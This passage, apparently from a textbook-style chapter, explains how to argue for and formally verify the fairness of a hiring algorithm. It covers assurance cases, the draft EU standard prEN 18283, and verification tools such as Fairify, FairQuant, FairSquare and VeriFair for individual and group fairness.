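### Assurance cases

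Even a complete set of documents can leave the reader to work out why the evidence should support the claim. An assurance case explains the connection in a structured argument. Engineers have long used such cases for safety. According to *Ethical Assurance* (2021), the University of York developed a common notation for them in the 1990s, for industries such as nuclear power and traffic management. *Annexe 5*, from Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, now lists fairness among the goals that a case can address.

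Sabuncuoglu and colleagues divide a case into a goal claim, context, strategy, property claims and evidence. The York notation adds assumptions and justifications. A case for the hiring tool might look like this:

| Element | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal claim | The quality that the case sets out to establish | The tool is fair enough to screen call-centre applicants |
| Context | The conditions under which the claim holds | Version 3.2, pass mark of 70, applicants in 2026 and 2027 |
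| Strategy | The plan for splitting the goal into smaller claims | Argue separately about the criterion, the work-sample test and the results |
| Property claims | Smaller claims that together support the goal | True positive rates differ by at most ten points; the work-sample test is equally reliable for both groups |
| Assumptions and justifications | What the argument takes for granted, and reasons for its choices | Applicants in 2027 will resemble those of early 2026 |
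| Evidence | Records that support the property claims | Decisions, test results, a study of the work-sample test |

When a fairness claim sets out its argument, an auditor can challenge the steps as well as the numbers. Suppose she shows that the work-sample test rewards familiarity with one brand of call-centre software, which more people in group A have used. The tool still selected 96 of the 120 people who count as qualified, but that figure no longer supports the goal.

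The layout also helps her spot evidence that only looks independent. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against pooling evidence without checking for shared causes of failure. If the employer added the tool's equal false positive rates to its case, they would not be an independent second reason for confidence, because both reasons would depend on the same work-sample test and a skewed test would undermine both.

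Hauer, Adler and Zweig, in *Assuring Fairness of Algorithmic Decision Making*, sketch an assurance case for a job-application system. Developers, lawyers, data scientists, ethicists and members of the affected groups first meet to collect examples of decisions they would consider unfair. They look for a fairness measure that can detect each kind of example, agree on thresholds and turn them into tests. They must record any kind of unfairness that no measure can detect. The assurance case is the argument that a system that passes the tests is fair enough. One of its supporting claims is that nobody has since published a new fairness measure worth considering, so a new paper could reopen the case.

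In their example, however, "fair enough" means fair enough to minimise the risk of lawsuits. That is the employer's interest, and it can differ from the applicants', since people who never learn why a tool rejected them are unlikely to sue. An assurance case can be sound and still have the wrong top-level goal.

Hauer and colleagues also rule out formal proof as evidence because, they argue, fairness has no formal specification. Sabuncuoglu and colleagues allow it, though they say the methods are hard to scale. The lack of a specification is a sound objection to proving that a system is "fair enough", but a much weaker one to proving a property claim already written as a formula.

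### The draft European standard

CEN and CENELEC are writing a standard on bias, prEN 18283, at the European Commission's request ("prEN" marks a draft European standard). Companies need not follow it, but if the Commission accepts the final version, developers that do will be presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the AI Act.

The text could still change. CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act* mentions a five-week consultation on a working draft sent out in March 2026. The draft opened for public comment in October, and DIN, the German standards body, lists the English version as a draft standard dated November 2026 in *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026).

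According to Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*, the current draft requires a developer to begin by identifying the groups at risk, starting from Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. That article prohibits discrimination on grounds such as sex, race, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation, as well as property and birth, for which few employers can have records. For each risk, the developer must choose a metric and justify it. According to the draft, no system can optimise all the metrics at once. The developer must also set error tolerances before testing, and record all of this in a "bias profile", part of the system's technical documentation.

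For the hiring tool, one entry might list the risk that the software overlooks qualified people from group B, the gap in true positive rates as the metric, the reason this gap matters more here than the gap in selection rates, and a limit of ten points. The draft puts the burden of proof on the developer, whose tests have to show that the system is acceptable. The results would also be used in other compliance work. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes that the draft standards on risk management and on datasets both refer to prEN 18283 in their requirements.

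Testing is mandatory for the data and the system's output, but only recommended for real-world outcomes. The developer of the hiring tool would have to check whether its training records represent group B properly and whether the tool's selections stay within the tolerance, but not who eventually got a job. If recruiters struck those 24 qualified applicants off the list, the mandatory tests could easily miss it. The distinction is practical, because a developer often can't see what its customers do with the software. But the employer has records of who was hired, which is the outcome applicants care about.

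The developer still chooses the metric. Davis and Schmidt warned in 2025 that a standard on bias could be too vague to guide anyone or too prescriptive for the variety of AI systems and social values. They also doubted whether technical bodies had the legitimacy to settle such questions. As Napolitano describes it, the draft asks developers to justify their choice rather than prescribing one. Two developers could therefore comply with incompatible ideas of fairness, which may be tolerable if other people can read and dispute their reasons.

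A regulator could audit a fairness claim that appears only in a bias profile, but most people, including a rejected applicant or her union, could not. Napolitano objects that the profile stays between the developer and the authorities, and that applicants have no right to know in advance which fairness objective a developer chose or what gap it considers acceptable. The drafting of EU standards for AI has drawn similar complaints. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, took up the matter with the Commission in November.

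### Does auditability favour what is easy to document?

Michael Power, an accounting scholar and critic of the spread of auditing, described an audit as "an active process of making things auditable" (quoted by Verma and colleagues). On this view, organisations must first produce things that auditors can inspect, and they naturally produce whatever is easy to record. Attention and money then go to what is recorded, whether or not the records capture what matters.

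The worry applies to almost everything in this section. A work-sample test is easier to score than years of good work. The American health software predicted patients' costs, which hospitals record very well, instead of their needs. An employer could spend its whole fairness budget on keeping the bias profile up to date and never ask why half of group A counts as qualified but only 30% of group B does. People can also be comfortable with an audited practice that is still unfair. Verma and colleagues cite Brian Pentland, who wrote that auditing turns untrustworthy practices "into a form that auditors and the public can be comfortable with".

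One reply is that vagueness doesn't protect what matters either. The employer can call its tool "unbiased" without looking into the reasons for the gap between A and B, and nobody can hold it to so vague a claim. A good assurance case also works in the opposite direction from the one Power's critique suggests. Its writers start with the goal and then ask what evidence they would need, which shows them where they have none. Requiring participants to record any unfairness they can't measure serves the same purpose.

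Outsiders can also sometimes measure a system's outcomes without the company's documentation. The campaign group Global Witness investigated who saw job ads on Facebook when the advertisers had not targeted either sex. Napolitano reports that in France, women made up 93% of the audience for preschool-teacher ads and 6% for mechanic ads. Dutch and French equality bodies later found Facebook's ad delivery system discriminatory, though its owner, Meta, rejected the French ruling.

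The reply is convincing about what people can learn from a specific claim, but less so about what organisations will do. A company can list a gap in its evidence and then leave it open for years without penalty, and making outcome tests optional encourages this. Because employers hold the records, requiring them to run those tests would answer more of Power's objection than adding another page to the bias profile.

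## Can it be proved that a protected attribute never changes a decision?

Suppose the employer claims that changing only an applicant's group on the form never changes the tool's decision. This is the simplest form of individual fairness. The claim requires no tolerance, sample or record of who is qualified, and it is refuted if two forms that differ only in group get different decisions. Testing cannot prove the claim, however many pairs are tested, because a proof has to cover every form that anyone could submit.

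Listing all the forms is rarely practical. *FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024) reports more than 435 trillion possible people for one credit-risk model with 20 inputs. Verification software therefore expresses the question as a set of mathematical constraints. It represents two copies of the model, gives both the same person with different values of the protected attribute, and requires the copies to reach different decisions. A program called a solver then searches for a person who satisfies these constraints. Anyone it finds is a counterexample. If it shows that no such person exists, the claim is proved.

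### A proof small enough to do by hand

Take a tool with two inputs, experience x (from 0 to 10 years) and group a (0 or 1). It selects an applicant when

x − 5 + ReLU(a − 0.2x) > 0

ReLU replaces a negative number with zero and leaves a positive number unchanged. Neural networks consist of many small units called neurons, which often apply this function. A neuron is active when its input to ReLU is positive. This tool has only one neuron, so there is little to check.

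When a = 0, the number going in is −0.2x, which is never positive. The neuron adds nothing, and the tool selects everyone with more than five years' experience. When a = 1, there are two cases:

- If x is 5 or more, then 1 − 0.2x is zero or negative. The neuron again adds nothing and the score is x − 5, as before.
- If x is below 5, the neuron is active and the score is x − 5 + 1 − 0.2x = 0.8x − 4. This is negative for every x below 5, so the tool rejects the applicant, as it does when a = 0.

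The group therefore never changes the decision, though it does change the score. A complete beginner gets −5 in one group and −4 in the other.

A second tool has 2a in place of a inside the ReLU. An applicant with four years' experience scores −1 when a = 0, and the tool rejects her. When a = 1, she scores 4 − 5 + (2 − 0.8) = 0.2, and the tool selects her. Anyone who can submit two forms can confirm this counterexample without seeing the formula, whereas the proof for the first tool required the formula.

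That proof also depends on details that an employer might change without much thought. If the employer lowers the first tool's cut-off from 0 to −1, an applicant with 3.9 years' experience scores −1.1 in one group and −0.88 in the other, so her group now decides the outcome. The range of inputs matters too, since the second tool passes if its developer considers only applicants with at least six years' experience. A claim of this kind must therefore state the range of inputs, the cut-off and the version.

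### Fairify

Every neuron can be active or inactive, so each one can double the number of cases. A network with 100 neurons could have 2^100 cases, or about 10^30. This is a worst case, and Vidal and Ferry (2026) point out in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* that problems this hard in theory can often be solved in practice. The best solvers for one common type of constraint problem have become a thousand to a million times faster since the early 2000s, partly because of better hardware.

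Solvers still need additional techniques to check fairness. For *Fairify*, Biswas and Rajan (2022) collected 25 networks with between 10 and 318 neurons, most of them from Kaggle, a website where data scientists share code. The networks predict whether a bank's customer will open a deposit account, whether a borrower is a good credit risk, or whether someone earns more than $50,000. They first gave the two-copy problem directly to a standard solver, which reached a verdict on only one network in the 30 hours allowed for each.

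The tool Fairify makes the problem smaller before calling the solver. It cuts the range of each input into pieces, dividing the possible people into 201 to 16,000 boxes, depending on the dataset. People in the same box resemble each other, so many neurons are inactive for all of them. Fairify calculates the highest number that could go into each neuron's ReLU anywhere in the box. If that number is zero or less, removing the neuron cannot change any decision there. For the remaining neurons, it uses the solver to check whether they can ever become active. These steps are sound, meaning that anything the solver then proves about the smaller network is also true of the original within that box.

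If the solver still has no answer after 100 seconds, Fairify takes a heuristic step, which usually works but carries no guarantee. It runs 1,000 simulated people through the network, looks for neurons that none of them activates, and removes those that seem least likely to matter. Someone outside the simulation might activate one of the removed neurons, so a proof about the pruned network is not a proof about the original. Biswas and Rajan suggest that the company use the pruned network instead, and they measured no loss of accuracy from doing so. This solves the problem if the company really makes the switch, which an auditor would have to check.

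The solver labels each box "certified" if it proves that the box contains no counterexample, "violated" if it finds one, and "unknown" if it runs out of time. One violated box refutes the claim for the whole network, and the network is certified only if every box is.

Fairify found violations in 19 of the 25 networks with half an hour per network, and in three of the other six with an hour and smaller boxes. It certified none of the 25 over the full range of inputs. Biswas and Rajan call the 22 networks with violations "verified", meaning only that Fairify reached a verdict on them.

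The boxes marked unknown could contain many violations. In its first half-hour on an income network with 221 neurons, Fairify got through only eight of the 16,000 boxes, and all eight were unknown. For a credit network with 24 neurons, it finished all 201 boxes, certifying 199 and finding violations in the other two. The credit network also fails, but its developer knows which boxes contain the violations.

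### How much of the range is fair?

One of Fairify's counterexamples is a pair of people who are both 89 years old, work 59 hours a week and differ only in race. This pair is enough to disprove the claim that race never changes a decision, but an employer could reasonably ask how much a violation matters if it involves nobody who is likely to apply.

Kim and colleagues built FairQuant, a tool that calculates what share of possible people a network provably treats alike. It calculates a range that must contain the network's output, rather than solving the constraints exactly. The range is never too narrow, so the method is sound, but it may be wider than necessary, in which case the result is "undecided".

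FairQuant illustrates its method with a small hiring network. The inputs are an interview score from 1 to 5, the applicant's sex, and experience from 0 to 5 years. That makes 60 possible applicants, or 30 pairs who differ only in sex. The network selects anyone whose output is above zero. On the first pass, the output lies between −0.2 and 2.64 for women and between −0.8 and 2.37 for men. Both ranges include zero, so this pass can't show whether sex changes any decision. FairQuant then splits the applicants by interview score. For scores of 4 and 5, both ranges lie entirely above zero, so the network selects all these applicants, and FairQuant certifies 12 of the 30 pairs as fair. A second split certifies the six pairs with a score of 3.

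The network treats men and women differently at some low interview scores. For example, it selects a woman with a score of 1 and three years' experience but rejects an otherwise identical man. Checking the remaining 12 pairs by hand reveals six like this, so the network makes the same decision for both people in 24 of the 30 pairs.

Libra, an older tool, also works with ranges. According to Kim and colleagues, it took several hours on a network with 20 hidden neurons (those between the inputs and the output). Biswas and Rajan say it doesn't supply counterexamples. FairQuant is much faster. Kim and colleagues ran it on Fairify's 25 networks and seven of their own, and it found counterexamples in all 32. For the credit and income networks, though, they tested a different protected attribute from the one in Fairify's main results.

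The number of neurons alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. FairQuant certified between 19% and 99.8% of possible people, depending on the network. Its largest network, which predicted reoffending from the COMPAS data, had 10,000 hidden neurons. In under two minutes, FairQuant certified 97.59% of possible people for that network and proved that it treats the remaining 2.4% unfairly. FairQuant certified only 19% for an income network with 128 hidden neurons. The income network has 13 inputs and the COMPAS network has six, which probably explains much of the difference.

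These shares give every possible person equal weight. In the hiring example, the network treats 80% of pairs alike, but it would treat no pair alike if every applicant had an interview score of 1 and at most three years' experience. Kim and colleagues note that their method can use a more realistic distribution. The result would then depend on a population model, an explicit probability distribution over the people the tool will assess.

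*Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (2025) and *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (2026) address similar questions about tree ensembles, which are models that combine many decision trees.

### Guarantees for one person or for everyone

A local guarantee, which covers a single person or people who closely resemble them, is much easier to obtain than a global one, which covers all possible inputs. FairProof, a cryptographic scheme discussed in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), issues local certificates to individual clients, but it provides no guarantee before the tool is in use.

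Local guarantees also help repair networks. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) presents ProF, a method that starts from a list of people whom a network treats inconsistently. ProF first retrains the network's earlier layers so that people who differ only in the protected attribute produce similar values there. A solver then finds a small change to the last layer that gives everyone around each listed person the same decision.

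The proof covers only the people on the list and inputs close to theirs. Elsewhere, the improvement has only been measured. Ma and colleagues report an average relative improvement in fairness of 95.93% across the full datasets and 93.16% across the whole range of inputs, compared with 71.44% and 72.67% for the best earlier method. A developer has good reason to want such a repair, but showing that the known cases were fixed and most others improved is weaker than proving that the attribute never changes a decision.

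### Training a network to be fair from the start

Ordinary networks keep failing fairness verification, so another approach is to train one that is guaranteed to pass. A network whose weights are all zero gives everyone the same answer, so it ignores the protected attribute, but it is not much use. In *Correct-By-Construction*, Zhang and Sun (2025) start close to that point, with tiny random weights, and run Fairify on the result. Fairify certified all six starting networks, taking between 2 and 38 minutes for each.

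Zhang and Sun then train the network in a way that should keep it fair. Before using each record, the software may replace the person's protected attribute with a random alternative. They set the probability of replacement so that, on average, no adjustment to the network pushes it towards treating the groups differently.

In tests on six datasets, changing the protected attribute never changed the decision for anyone in the test data. With ordinary training, the decision stayed the same for 97% of people in one income test but only 26% in a test that changed the sex of law students. Accuracy fell by about 0.7 percentage points on average, but on the COMPAS data it fell from 72.5% to 67.8%.

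The guarantee is weaker than the title suggests. Under the central theorem, a network is "expected" to remain fair after each adjustment, which means on average over random replacements. Larger samples make a departure from that average less likely but don't rule it out. Only the starting networks went through a verifier. Zhang and Sun consider a final check unnecessary, but an auditor should ask for one, because a claim about every possible applicant needs a proof about the weights the company uses.

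How large a network anyone has certified therefore depends on what counts as a certificate. These are the largest results of each kind in the work described here:

| Result | Size | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Fairify on the starting networks of Zhang and Sun | 124 hidden neurons | Fair over the whole range of inputs, before training, with accuracy between 56% and 76% |
| FairQuant, by Kim and colleagues | 10,000 hidden neurons, six inputs | Fair for 97.59% of possible people and unfair for the rest |
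| Training method of Zhang and Sun | About 8.4 million parameters | Fair over the whole range of inputs, but only in expectation |

### Clusters of discrimination

A search for pairs treats all violations alike. If the cut-off is 0.5, a change of race that moves a score from 0.49 to 0.51 counts the same as one that moves it from 0.05 to 0.95. In *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters*, Akash, Kumar and colleagues (2025) measure severity by trying different combinations of protected attributes, such as race, sex and age, in one person's data and counting the distinct bands the scores fall into. Each band is 0.05 wide on a scale from 0 to 1, so there can be at most 20.

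They applied this to 20 of Fairify's networks. In six of the 12 income networks, they found people whose scores could fall in any of the 20 bands, from almost certain rejection to almost certain acceptance, when only their protected attributes changed. Cases this extreme were rare. In another income network, they found an average of 2,245 people whose treatment depended on a protected attribute, but only about four of them had scores that spanned 19 bands, the maximum for that network.

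HyFair uses a solver to find a first violation and then searches at random for worse ones, so its counts are minimums. Proving that nobody's scores spread over more than, say, five bands would require six copies of the network instead of two, and each added copy makes the proof harder.

A solver's failure to find a violation proves fairness only if the search covered every possibility and the constraints describe the network correctly. Akash and colleagues describe two of the bank networks as certified fair because HyFair's solver found no violation in either, but in the same comparison Fairify found violations in both. For one of the two, the scores spread over about five bands on average, too far apart for rounding to explain.

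When the network with 2,245 violations was retrained on examples of its own mistakes, the number fell to 1,244, but the worst case rose from 19 bands to 20. An auditor who counted only violations would have recorded an improvement and missed the increase in the worst case.

### The proxy objection

If a verifier certifies a trained network over the whole range of inputs, the network makes exactly the decisions it would make if everyone belonged to group A. In the worked example, the first tool was a complicated way of selecting people with more than five years' experience. Its developer could have removed the group from the inputs without changing any of its decisions.

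A tool that never receives the protected attribute passes automatically, and a list of its inputs is enough to prove it. Verification is more useful when a company buys a finished network that already takes the attribute as an input. In practice, it has so far mainly been used to refute claims, since none of the ordinarily trained networks in Fairify's collection has been certified.

A tool that passes can still treat the groups very differently. Suppose it selects applicants when x − 5 − 2d is above 0, where x is years of experience and d is 1 for people who live in the east of the city and 0 for everyone else. Suppose also that, among applicants with six years' experience, 90% of group B and 10% of group A live in the east. The tool then selects 90% of these applicants from group A and 10% from group B. It still passes because group isn't an input, so changing only an applicant's group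 can't change the decision. The address is a proxy, an input that carries much of the same information as the protected attribute.

*Provable Fairness for Neural Network Models using Formal Verification* (Borca-Tasciuc, Guo and colleagues, 2022) makes the same objection and measures the two problems separately. The first measure, which the paper links to disparate treatment, is how many people would get a different decision if only their protected attribute changed. The second, which it links to disparate impact, applies one group's decision rule to both groups and compares how often it accepts members of each. Any remaining difference must come from the other inputs.

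In their experiments, randomly shuffling race in the training data often did well on the first measure but did not greatly reduce the second. Borca-Tasciuc and colleagues had more success when they added training examples based on people whose decisions changed with their race. Zhang and Sun also randomise the protected attribute during training, so there is little reason to expect their networks to be free of proxies.

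Likewise, if the employer's tool never receives the applicant's group, the claim at the start of this section is true, no matter how much the two selection rates differ.

### Allowing small differences in other features

A stronger version of the property requires the same decision even when two people also differ slightly in other ways. Biswas and Rajan give the example of two people of different races whose ages are up to five years apart. Any tool that meets this condition also meets the original one, because the difference in age can be zero. They ran two rounds of these tests on their 25 networks and found violations in 21 networks in one round and 22 in the other. Again, they certified none of the networks over the whole range.

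If the condition allows a difference of one year's experience, a yes-or-no tool can meet it for everyone only by ignoring experience completely. An applicant from group A with three years must get the same decision as one from group B with four, who must get the same decision as one from group A with five, and so on up to ten. Even the simple rule of selecting people with more than five years' experience therefore fails.

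This makes the stronger version useful against a suspected proxy. If the two people being compared may live in different parts of the city, a proof shows that address doesn't affect the tool's decisions, and the tool that penalises people in the east fails. For a feature that ought to count, such as experience, a local version makes more sense. With an allowance of one year, the five-year rule passes for everyone with at most four years' experience or more than six, and the developer can report how many applicants that covers.

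Someone still has to decide which features belong on the list. Addresses are a fairly easy case for call-centre work. Career breaks are harder because they can stand in for sex, but an employer may have a good reason to want recent practice. Features that look harmless individually can also reveal a person's group when combined, and two people from different groups may differ in all of them by far more than a small allowance covers. To rule out every such combination, a developer might have to remove nearly everything the tool uses to tell qualified applicants from unqualified ones.

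## Can equal selection rates across groups be proved?

A tool can select two groups at very different rates even if an applicant's group never changes the tool's decision. To rule that out, an employer has to make a claim about rates, for instance that the impact ratio is at least 0.8. Software can prove such claims, but only relative to a population model, which states how common each kind of applicant is, because a selection rate depends on how many people submit each possible form. A proof that the protected attribute never changes a decision needs no population model, since it covers every possible form.

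Suppose a tool selects anyone with more than five years' experience, and every length of experience from 0 to 10 years is equally common in group A. The tool then selects half of A. Its impact ratio depends on what the population model assumes about B:

| Experience in group B (all lengths equally common) | Share of B selected | Impact ratio | Four-fifths rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 8 years | 3/8 = 37.5% | 0.75 | Fails |
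| 0 to 9 years | 4/9 = 44.4% | 0.89 | Passes |

Both verdicts are theorems about the same program. The result changes when the longest experience in B reaches 8 years and 4 months, so an employer could turn a fail into a pass by assuming slightly more experienced applicants, without changing the software.

### Trapping a rate between two bounds

The selection rate is easy to calculate exactly when the model has one input. With several inputs, the region of selected applicants can have a very complicated shape, so verifiers usually compute bounds on the rate instead.

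Suppose a rule adds a test score from 0 to 10 to years of experience, also from 0 to 10, and selects anyone whose total is above 10. If all combinations are equally common, the applicants fill a square and the rule selects the half above its diagonal. If the square is divided into four equal boxes, the rule selects everyone in the top right box, rejects everyone in the bottom left, and splits the other two, so the selection rate must lie between 25% and 75%. With 16 boxes the range narrows to 37.5% to 62.5%, and with 100 boxes to 45% to 55%.

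Bounds on two groups' selection rates give bounds on their ratio. If both groups had this distribution, the true ratio would be 1, but with 16 boxes we could prove only that it was at least 37.5/62.5, or 0.6. With 100 boxes we could prove that it was at least 45/55, or 0.82, which is enough for the four-fifths rule. But the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of inputs. At ten slices per input, two inputs need 100 boxes and eight need 100 million.

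### FairSquare

FairSquare was an early tool for proving group fairness with boxes. *Fairness as a Program Property* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2016) explains the method with a small hiring program. The program hires applicants from top-five colleges, and others if their years of experience minus their college's rank exceeds −5. It does not use ethnicity as an input. In the population model, colleges have an average rank of 25, experience averages 10 years, and minority applicants' colleges rank five places lower. Under these assumptions, the program hires about 19% of majority applicants and 9% of minority applicants, an impact ratio of 0.48.

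FairSquare combines the program and the population model into one logical formula that describes the people selected from a group. A solver searches for boxes that lie entirely inside the region the formula describes. The boxes don't overlap, so their probabilities add up to a lower bound on the region's probability. The same search outside the region gives an upper bound. FairSquare keeps adding boxes until the bounds show whether the ratio of selection rates is above the threshold.

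The boxes also serve as a certificate. An auditor who has the program can check that each box lies within the required region and add up the probabilities, so she doesn't have to trust the search that found the boxes.

*Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama, 2019) reports FairSquare's results on its own 39 test problems, which combine 13 classifiers with three population models. The classifiers are tiny, with at most six inputs, and the neural networks among them have at most two hidden neurons. FairSquare settled 35 problems but reached the 15-minute limit on the other four.

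### Sampling simulated applicants

Bastani and colleagues built a faster tool, VeriFair, which draws simulated applicants from the population model, runs them through the classifier and counts how many it selects. This requires only black-box access. After n simulated applicants from a group, the true rate is within ε of the observed one, except with probability δ:

ε = √[ (3/5 × ln(log₁.₁ n + 1) + 5/9 × ln(24/δ)) / n ]

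An ordinary margin of error assumes that the tester fixed the sample size in advance. Someone who keeps checking and stops as soon as the result looks clear will be wrong more often than that margin suggests. VeriFair's margin is somewhat wider but remains valid whenever it stops, so it can keep sampling until the margin no longer includes the threshold.

For the five-year rule, suppose the user allows a one-in-ten-billion chance of a wrong verdict. If B's experience runs from 0 to 9 years, the ratio is 0.89, and VeriFair would need roughly 35,000 simulated applicants per group to confirm that the rule passes. If it runs from 0 to 8 years, the ratio is 0.75, and VeriFair would need about 93,000 per group to confirm that the rule fails. The second case takes more applicants because its ratio is closer to 0.8. If the ratio were exactly 0.8, VeriFair would never stop.

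With the same one-in-ten-billion chance of error, VeriFair solved all 39 of FairSquare's problems in under 200 seconds each, and it gave the same answer as FairSquare wherever both gave one. All 13 classifiers met the required impact ratio of 0.85 under the population model that treats every feature as independent, but seven of them failed under both of the other models, which allow features to depend on one another. A developer who assumes independence is assuming that no other feature is a proxy for sex, in which case a tool that doesn't use sex must select men and women equally often.

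VeriFair's largest test involved a neural network that decides whether a sketch shows a dog. Two other networks served as the population model, drawing dogs in the style of Americans and of people elsewhere. The classifier and population model had about 16 million parameters in total. The criterion was equal opportunity, which required the classifier to recognise dogs in both styles about equally often. VeriFair took 10 to 12 minutes to find that the classifier failed. It recognised dogs drawn in the non-American style only about 0.59 times as often as those in the American style, and the required ratio was 0.85. The VeriFair result best known for its size is therefore a disproof of fairness. When Bastani and colleagues lowered the required ratio to 0.60, the run took 84 hours, even though they allowed a higher chance of error. At 0.59, it had not finished after 96 hours.

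VeriFair is between a proof and a statistical test. Like a test, it relies on a random sample and can be wrong. But the sample comes from a distribution that someone has written down, so it can be as large as the computer allows, and the verdict applies to the classifier and that distribution rather than to actual applicants. VeriFair produces no boxes for an auditor to check, so she would have to run it again with her own random numbers. Bastani and colleagues suggest that a company without a population model could feed in real applicants as they arrive. VeriFair would then be an ordinary statistical test, and an unfair tool could stay in use until enough people had applied.

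*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks Against Group Fairness* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2021) also runs simulated people through the network, but uses the results to build a Markov chain, a set of states with a probability for each step between them. For a network that predicts income, the simplest chain has a starting state, one state for each sex and one for each prediction. The software simulates people until it has counted enough steps from every state, which took 2,850 people here. The probability of one of the predictions was 84.8% for women and 88.0% for men. The gap of 3.1 percentage points was well within the tolerance of ten.

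These experiments allowed a 10% chance that the measured gap was off by more than one point, a far weaker guarantee than VeriFair's. The weaker guarantee probably explains some of the method's speed. In six tests on three networks with six layers each, the method took less than a second per test, while VeriFair took between 2 and 245 seconds and FairSquare produced no result within 15 minutes.

A chain can include extra states for other features or for neurons, which helps locate the source of a gap. One credit network failed on age, with a gap of 16.8 points between age groups. Sun and colleagues adjusted the neurons that contributed most, which reduced the gap to 11.3 points, still over the limit, and lowered accuracy from 100% to 94.5%. The unrepaired network had still passed on age in the speed comparison, which merged the ages into two groups and used a tolerance of 0.15.

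### Certain bounds for more inputs

Vidal and Ferry describe another method, Justicia, which treats group fairness as a problem of stochastic satisfiability. Ordinary satisfiability means finding out whether some combination of true and false values makes a formula true. The stochastic version gives some of the values probabilities, such as a 30% chance that an applicant has a degree, and involves calculating how likely the formula is to be true. If the formula means "the tool selects this applicant", that probability is a selection rate. Justicia also provides explicit error bounds.

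*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) again uses boxes. Its software starts with a single box that contains every possible applicant, so the bounds on the selection rate start at 0% and 100%. It calculates a range for the network's output across the box, much as FairQuant does. If the range shows that the network selects everyone in the box, the software adds the box's probability to the lower bound. If it shows that the network rejects everyone, the software subtracts that probability from the upper bound. Otherwise it splits the box and repeats the calculation on the parts, taking the most probable boxes first. Calculating a range takes much less computation than calling a solver. On FairSquare's neural-network problems, the method settled four that FairSquare could not, each in under a minute. On those that both settled,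 its median time was 4 seconds, compared with 44 for FairSquare.

Boetius and colleagues tested the method's limits with MiniACSIncome, a set of problems they created from US census data. In each problem, the method must check whether a small network meets demographic parity between the sexes when predicting who earns more than $50,000. The easiest version has one input, sex, and the hardest has eight, including age, education and weekly working hours. The number of possible people grows from two with one input to 38,000 with four and 2.4 billion with eight. With up to three inputs, checking every possible person was faster than using the new method. On a desktop computer without a graphics card, the new method handled up to seven inputs in less than 30 minutes but exceeded the one-hour limit with eight, and even a short application form can have more inputs than that.

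The size of the network mattered much less. With four inputs, the running time was about the same for ten neurons as for 10,000. This may not hold for harder tasks, since the larger networks were no more accurate here and may have learned rules as simple as those of the smaller ones.

Part of the difficulty is inherent, because the problem is #P-hard, as Boetius and colleagues point out. This means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logical formula. By contrast, a proof about a protected attribute only has to establish whether one solution exists. Newer methods try to choose better places to split. *BaB-prob* (2025) splits on the state of individual neurons, which Boetius and colleagues had called promising but difficult because the resulting regions are no longer boxes. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient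 Probabilistic Hull Generation*, use samples to find the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable outputs and fit the boxes around it. They report that their method is up to ten times as fast as basic branch and bound, but on problems such as landing a rocket, not on fairness.

| Method | Strength of the verdict | Largest problems settled | Where it slows or fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairSquare | Certain | Decision trees with 44 nodes; networks with two hidden neurons | No verdict on 4 of 39 small problems in 15 minutes |
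| VeriFair | One-in-ten-billion chance of error | 16 million parameters, including the population model | Ratios very close to the threshold; very rare groups |
| Markov chain of Sun and colleagues | 10% chance that the gap is off by more than one point | Six-layer networks; a small text classifier | About half an hour for the text classifier |
| Branch and bound of Boetius and colleagues | Certain, apart from rounding errors | Seven inputs with ten neurons; four inputs with 10,000 | More than an hour with eight inputs |

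Boetius and colleagues prefer bounds that hold with certainty for high-risk uses. High risk is a good reason to avoid a 10% chance of error, but a weak one to avoid a chance of one in ten billion. Their software does not account for rounding errors in computer arithmetic, and a mistaken population model is much more likely to make the result wrong than either rounding or a one-in-ten-billion chance of error.

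### Certificates for a changing population

An employer can't know exactly who will apply next year, but it could try to prove that its tool stays within tolerance for every population close enough to the one it has seen. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, measure closeness by Wasserstein distance, roughly the smallest average change in people's data that would turn one population into the other. Their certificate gives an upper bound on the gap between groups in any population within a chosen distance. They also show how to choose the distance so that, with high probability, the certificate covers the population a sample came from.

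Such a certificate has to allow for the most damaging change possible. In the example where B's experience runs from 0 to 9 years, the impact ratio is 0.89. If everyone in B with between 5 and 5.4 years' experience had exactly 5 years instead, the ratio would fall to 0.8, with an average change of about three days per person across the group. If everyone's experience in B fell by the same proportion, the ratio would not reach 0.8 until the average loss was four months. The employer could therefore certify the ratio only against very small shifts, although real populations seldom change in the most damaging way.

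The certificate also does not cover some ordinary changes. Ehyaei and colleagues treat a change in someone's group or recorded outcome as infinitely large, so the size of each group and its qualified share must stay fixed. A recruitment drive that raised the qualified share of group B from 30% to 40% would not be covered, whatever distance the employer chose.

*Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition* (2022) instead gives a guaranteed upper limit on the model's loss (a measure of its errors) across nearby populations in which the groups have equal base rates. It does not limit the impact ratio, and it cannot certify anything if no such population is close enough. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) limits how much worse a group-fairness violation can become when the data distribution shifts, whatever the cause. Its example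 uses data on people and incomes in US states, where changes between 2014 and 2018 could make a classifier trained on the 2014 data less fair and less accurate.

### The population model as an untested claim

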